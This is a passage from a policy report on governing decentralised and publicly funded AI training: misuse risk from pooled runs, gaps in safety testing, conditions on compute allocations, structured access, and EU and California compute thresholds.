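Someone who wants to misuse AI therefore has little reason to join or organise a training run. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a fifteen-thousandth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B, a far weaker model. Joining a run is even less useful than organising one, because contributors do not choose the training data. At present, pooled pre-training adds almost nothing to the misuse risk from open-weight models.

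That could change if companies stopped publishing strong models, which is a real possibility. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter most in that case. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Even under a ban, copies of Kimi and Ergo would still circulate, so a pool would have to train a better model than the last published ones before it added much to the danger. No pool has come close to doing so.

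Better safeguards in open-weight models could also make pre-training more valuable to someone who wants to misuse AI. Experiments by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that developers can filter out some dangerous knowledge before a model learns it, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning does not easily restore it. If all the leading open-weight developers did this, such a person would have more to gain than today from training a capable model from scratch on text they chose. The people who control a shared computing pool could do that, so it would matter a good deal who they were.

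Pools that run models deserve more attention than they get. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, Ergo needs 2.2 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. Most people who want to use it must rent data-centre chips from a company that can close their account. A network that let people run large open-weight models cheaply without such a company could add to the risk immediately, because the capable models already exist.

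### Safety tests in published runs

Reports on decentralised models cover whether training worked in much more detail than what the model might do. Lidin and colleagues report tests of Covenant-72B's knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and ability to follow instructions. None of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmful requests or knows anything that would help someone build a weapon. The researchers describe fine-tuning data covering conversation, code, mathematics, science and tasks for AI agents, but don't mention examples meant to teach refusals.

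*Agora* examines how well Pluralis-8B learned, how fast it trained, and how the system coped as machines joined and left. Its protections are for the training run. The Authorizer checks that newcomers are running the right software. Covenant AI also protected its training run, scaling each update relative to the median size so that no contributor could dominate the average. Such measures help prevent sabotage, but a model can be dangerous without having been sabotaged.

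The lack of safety tests probably did little harm in these cases, because Covenant-72B is weaker than many models that anyone can download, and Pluralis-8B is smaller still. Skipping such tests would be worse in a project whose model came close to the best open-weight models.

The compute and expertise these tests require are not a good reason to skip them. Running 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each through a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/330,000 of the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Writing good questions and judging the answers requires experts, but a project could use tests that others have already developed.

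The timing of tests is harder to fix. A company that trains in private can test the finished model before deciding whether to publish it. In a run like Covenant-72B, every node has the complete model when training ends, and the organiser may have published earlier versions during training. Tests can prevent a release only if the organisers run them during training and are prepared to stop the run. Splitting the model between contributors, as Pluralis does, gives the organisers more time to decide whether to release it.

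### Allocations

The argument is weakest for publicly funded computing time. Applicants give their names, belong to an eligible organisation and explain to reviewers what they plan to do. One operator runs the machine and can end a job at any time, and every standard award is far smaller than what a frontier model requires. Someone who wanted 1,000 H100-hours for misuse could rent them for about $2,000, which would be quicker than writing a proposal and waiting up to three months for an answer.

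Honest mistakes are a more plausible danger. Grant holders usually decide for themselves what is safe to publish, and NAIRR requires them to share their research products openly. With more than 800 projects, that means many separate judgements. Most projects carry no serious risk. For example, a program that recognises farm pests is harmless in almost anyone's hands. But a reviewer could apply all of NAIRR's standard criteria without considering what would happen if the finished model became public.

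### Federations

In a federation of hospitals, the members are known and bound by contracts, and there is usually a central office that can halt training. The federation's models typically do one narrow job, such as outlining a tumour, and would be of little use to a criminal. Each member generally receives a full copy of the model, so every new member is another party that could leak it. Leaking a tumour model would mainly be a privacy problem.

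Comparing federated models with today's open-weight models can be misleading, however, because federations exist to use data that nobody else has. The drug companies in MELLODDY, for example, used confidential measurements to improve their predictions of drug safety. A model that better predicts which molecules are harmful helps chemists avoid them, but it could also help someone looking for them. No public model has been trained on those measurements, so the capabilities of Kimi or Ergo may not indicate how much risk such a model would add.

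Kryś and colleagues count access to private data among the benefits of decentralised AI, and their examples include conversations and CCTV recordings. A federation of camera owners could train a powerful surveillance system without any recording leaving its owner. The people in the recordings would still have reason to object, even though the federation's members would be identifiable and their contracts might be in order.

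### Permissionless runs

The argument applies best to open networks. They admit people the organisers cannot identify, pay them to stay, and can leave dozens of complete copies of the model in private hands. So far, though, the models trained on them have been too weak to add much to what people can already download, and the largest training runs have still depended on a company or a few individuals.

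The size of a training run is a poor guide to when shared computing will become dangerous. A network that trained a much larger model would add little to misuse if companies were already publishing better models and the organisers could shut the network down. A smaller network could be more worrying if it ran the best open-weight models cheaply for anonymous users and no one could switch it off.

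## Attaching conditions to access

Anyone who provides computing time or access to a model can attach conditions. The provider can review applicants' plans, check their identities, restrict them to an approved project, require safety tests before they publish a model, and release the computing time or the model in stages. Public schemes already review proposals, check identities and limit use, but they do much less about safety testing and staged release.

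### What the public schemes require

According to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), NAIRR applicants must name everyone on the team, including students, use an email address from their institution, and declare any export-controlled code or health records. NAIRR then publishes the project leader's name and employer, a project summary and the resources awarded. Publishing these details costs almost nothing and lets outsiders spot a worrying project and object. NAIRR also requires progress reports and a final report. More security rules may follow, because NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) makes the new Operations Center responsible for setting them.

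In the UK, larger awards get closer review. For a Gateway award of up to 10,000 GPU-hours, one UKRI staff member checks whether the project is in scope, whether the computing would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about compliance. UKRI's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, and ethical and responsible research was one of its four criteria. At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, the largest award would provide about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

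Users of Isambard-AI also accept a contract on behalf of their institution. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* limit them to the approved project, require them to share useful results with the public, and forbid commercial use. The ban on commercial use is hard to reconcile with the awards for companies developing products, which presumably have separate agreements. The institution vouches for its answers to background checks and is responsible for obeying export controls and, where relevant, the EU's AI Act. The university can halt a program or suspend an account. Each user gets a separate ID for each project and logs in through an approved institution, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*.

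The same policy bans using the machine to "mine, harvest or farm cryptocurrency" for non-research purposes, and even cryptocurrency research needs the director's approval. A researcher who used an allocation to join a training run like Covenant-72B would earn tokens, so the ban might well apply. This makes it hard to combine public computing with token-funded networks, even when both are meant to train the same open model.

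### Tests and staged release

Neither Bristol's main terms nor NAIRR's proposal instructions require a test for dangerous capabilities before a team publishes a model. Both schemes push researchers towards openness, which is right for nearly all projects but leaves no obvious point at which to stop the rare dangerous release. A funder could create one by asking applicants whether they plan to publish a general-purpose model, and requiring test results only from those who do. Other applicants, such as a team building a farm-pest classifier, would only have to answer one extra question.

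UKRI already releases some computing time in stages to avoid waste. Startup Mag reports that teams new to AIRR spend the first month of an Innovator award on trial. They get the rest of their hours only after showing that their project works at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of about 14 GPUs running all month. A funder could use the same approach for safety, holding back the final hours of a large training run until the team had tested an intermediate version of the model.

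Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, watching for misuse before each new release. A project might first let its partners test a model, then let approved researchers use it on the project's servers, and publish the parameters last. The developer can delay the next stage if it finds problems, but it can't take back the parameters once they are published.

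### Checking who rents chips

Most people who want a lot of computing power rent it, so cloud companies are another place to check identities. A 2023 executive order in the United States required cloud providers to verify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges such checks technically straightforward for a single provider. They are harder when a customer splits the work between several. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 percent of rated speed. If the customer divides that equally between ten companies, each sees only 700,000 hours.

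Automatic detection has a similar weakness. Software can use signals such as power use and network traffic to tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work, and that it becomes less accurate when customers spread training over several providers.

Identity checks could still reach some contributors to permissionless runs. Someone who rents eight B200s has to pay a cloud company, which may know their name even if the run's organiser does not. But the average contributor to Covenant-72B supplied only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of 10^25 FLOP, so a provider that looked only for very large customers would not notice such a contributor.

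### Studying a large model on someone else's hardware

Toby Shevlane proposed structured access in 2022 as an alternative to publishing a model's parameters. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely. It can then restrict what they do, and they cannot retrain the model to remove the restrictions. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what outside researchers would need from such a system. They found commercial interfaces too limited for much of their work, and recommended special research interfaces that would let researchers, for example, fine-tune a model or inspect its internal calculations.

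The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University leads with $9 million from NSF, provides this kind of inspection for open-weight models. It works as follows:

1. NDIF keeps a large model loaded on its GPUs.
2. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, specifying which internal values to read or change.
3. NDIF runs the program on a copy of the model that many researchers share.
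4. It sends back only the values the researcher requested.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" 90 percent of the time, but only 2 percent of the time when the text names the Colosseum instead. The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, replacing the internal values at one layer with those from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 68 percent, the replacement has restored

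(68 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 75 percent

of the difference, so those values probably carry much of the information about the city. Commercial services that return only text don't allow this experiment.

Sharing a model makes such work much cheaper. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual precision. That is too much for a machine with eight H100s, so running it takes two such machines. At two dollars per GPU-hour, 16 H100s cost about $280,000 a year, and one researcher would leave them idle most of the time. The same money would buy about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training, enough for a 41-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. Meta used about 190 times as much compute to train its model. For anyone who wants to understand how large models work, shared access to an existing one is far better value than training a new one.

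NDIF's whole $9 million would buy enough chip time for one run about 13 times the size of Covenant-72B, though the grant also has to pay for staff and software. Such a run would help people who need control over the training data, such as those who study filtering, but would do little for the many researchers who want to compare several existing models.

Researchers who use NDIF depend on it to choose suitable models, and they can't use it to pre-train one. They also still need a company's agreement to inspect its closed models. Structured access prevents misuse only when the parameters are not already available, so conditions on the use of NDIF protect the service more than the public. Someone whom it turned away could download the same open-weight model and rent chips elsewhere.

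### Compute thresholds

Some laws impose duties on anyone who trains a model using more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold, whether the chips were granted, rented or pooled. The table converts the main thresholds into chip time and cost, assuming H100s that run at 40 percent of their rated speed and cost two dollars an hour each.

| Threshold | What it means | H100-hours | Chip cost | Compared with Covenant-72B |
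|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: normally a general-purpose model | 70,000 | $140,000 | About a fifth |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumed to pose systemic risk | 7 million | $14 million | 21 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | California: a frontier model | 70 million | $140 million | 210 times |

The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It applies to models that generate language, or that produce images or video from text. The Commission treats the figure as a guide, so the rules may not cover a model above it that can do only a narrow job. They may also cover an unusually capable model below it. A hospital federation's tumour-outlining model would not count as general-purpose, however much compute its members used.

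Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, providers must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

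The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and research on a model before it reaches the market. The Commission also raised the general-purpose threshold to 10^23 FLOP after a consultation, because several of its examples below that level were models that academics or non-profit groups had trained only for research. But universities are not automatically exempt. A public body that supplies a model free of charge can be a provider if it does so in the course of a commercial activity. This could matter to a holder of the largest UK Innovator award, which provides about twice the threshold, if they use it all on one model and later build a service around it.

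Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from the documentation duties and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. To qualify, they must publish the parameters and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free, so a research-only licence would lose the exemption. The European Commission does let exempt providers check identities before download, if the checks don't discriminate unfairly, and include narrow licence terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

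California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no open-source exemption like the EU's, but no pooled training run has come close to its computing threshold for frontier models. It also provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

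Congress is considering broader rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, describes three main proposals, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. For a run like Covenant-72B, approval could come too late, because the node owners would already have complete copies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. In a run spread over dozens of owners, the organiser seems the only place to put an evaluator. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The effect of these bills on universities and collective runs would depend largely on how Congress defined a developer and an advanced model.

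### Who is responsible for a shared model

When several parties build a model together, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though the whole consortium may be. Covenant AI would therefore probably be the provider of Covenant-72B. The model generates text and training it took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would normally count as general-purpose. It is well below the systemic-risk threshold, and its Apache licence should qualify it for the open-source exemption. Covenant AI would then have to adopt a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, while the people who supplied chips would have no obligations.

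INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B were trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Consilience used more, but its organisers could argue that the model is not capable enough to count, because it does no better than guessing on MMLU. Marin's planned run would reach about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. If decentralised runs had kept growing 20-fold a year, one would have crossed that threshold about a year after Covenant-72B, but growth in 2026 was much slower.

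Someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that threshold is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or training on some 370 billion more tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A country that exceeded the threshold when retraining Tapestry's base model would have to document only its own changes.

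These rules depend on providers to report their own compute. Ansari points out that the EU, the UK and the United States have no independent technical means of checking such figures. This matters less for a run like Covenant-72B, because the organisers publish the number of parameters and tokens, and anyone can estimate the training compute by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. Compute is harder to check in Teutonic's contests, because each winner trains the previous winner's model in private and the organiser may not know the total. Two hundred small changes could add up to a lot of compute even if no single contestant came near the one-third threshold.

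A network without a coordinator would be even harder to regulate, since a group of anonymous node owners can't file a notification or pay a fine. This problem is mostly hypothetical for now because every large run has had an identifiable organiser, and the Commission's approach works as long as that remains true.

### Who wins the awards

Vetting may favour institutions that already have money, contacts and experience. NAIRR, for example, prefers teams that have already worked at a similar scale, according to Dahan and colleagues. Michael and Middelkoop give a sample request they rate as excellent, which asks for 50,000 GPU-hours and justifies the figure with timings from the team's own earlier work. A weaker sample asks for 72,000, although the experiments it cites each took 2,000 or fewer. Reviewers have good reason to prefer the first, but a group that has never had a large machine will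 find such a request much harder to write.

In the UK, academic projects in the 2026 open access call had to be led by someone at lecturer level or above, which ruled out most junior researchers as leaders. Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before. Small companies had to pay at least 30 percent of a project's costs, and more if the work was close to a finished product. Other schemes are closed to outsiders. At Empire AI, a New York computing consortium, project leaders must work for a member institution unless the director makes an exception.

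Awards are widespread, but the published figures don't show whether they are fair. NAIRR had reached 48 states after 18 months, according to NSF, and later reached all 50. Since almost every state has at least one large research university, that could happen even if small colleges won very little. Britain's 414 university projects came from 43 institutions, an average of almost ten each, although the UK has well over a hundred universities. Neither set of figures includes success rates by type of institution. NAIRR's winners can be counted from its public list, but calculating success rates would also require data on rejected proposals.

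UKRI used a different selection method in its 2026 call. Each applicant reviewed up to five proposals from a separate pool, so a harsh score could not improve the reviewer's own chances. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers. They gave priority to the top tier, drawing lots if necessary, and could use a lottery to choose from the middle one. Random selection reduces the advantage of a famous name among proposals of similar quality, though reputation can still affect which tier a proposal reaches. If UKRI follows up with both winners and losers of the draw, it will also have the comparison group that the first British evaluation lacked.

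The rules that most disadvantage newcomers do little for safety. Requiring experience with large machines mainly prevents wasted computing hours, which small trial awards can also do. That experience doesn't make a team less likely to publish something dangerous. Identity checks and a question about release plans are easier for applicants to meet and more relevant to misuse, although requiring an institutional email address still excludes independent researchers.

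### Comparing the options

Conditions are easiest to enforce while someone controls the machine or the model, and hardest to enforce once many people have copies of the model. The costs in the table are only a rough guide because they come from different kinds of project.

| Way to widen access | Barrier it removes | Cost | Who gains control | Where conditions can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public allocation | Too few chips | £250–300 million for the first stage of AIRR; free to academic users | The grant holder, within the approved project | Application, login, during the run and before publication |
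| Shared hosting of an open-weight model | Too few chips to run and inspect it | About $280,000 a year in chip time for a 405-billion-parameter model | The researcher over the experiment, the host over the choice of models | Each request, though users can go elsewhere |
| Structured access to a closed model | No permission to study it | Mainly the developer's staff time and security | The developer | Contract and each request |
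| Federated learning | Data that cannot move | A suitable machine, staff and legal work at every site | Members and the coordinator, under their agreement | Membership and each site's approval of a project |
| Joint model-building project | Data, money and skills scattered among institutions | Staff and computing from every partner | Mostly the central organisers | Membership agreement, before training starts |
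| Permissionless training run | No single owner with enough chips | For Covenant-72B, about $670,000 in chip time at two dollars per H100-hour, or $1.8 million at the estimated rental price of the B200s it used | The organiser during training; node owners too if they hold full copies | Entry rules and software, but hardly at all after training |
| Publishing open weights | The cost of pre-training | Free to download, after the developer has paid for training | Anyone who downloads the model | Tests before publication, then only the licence |
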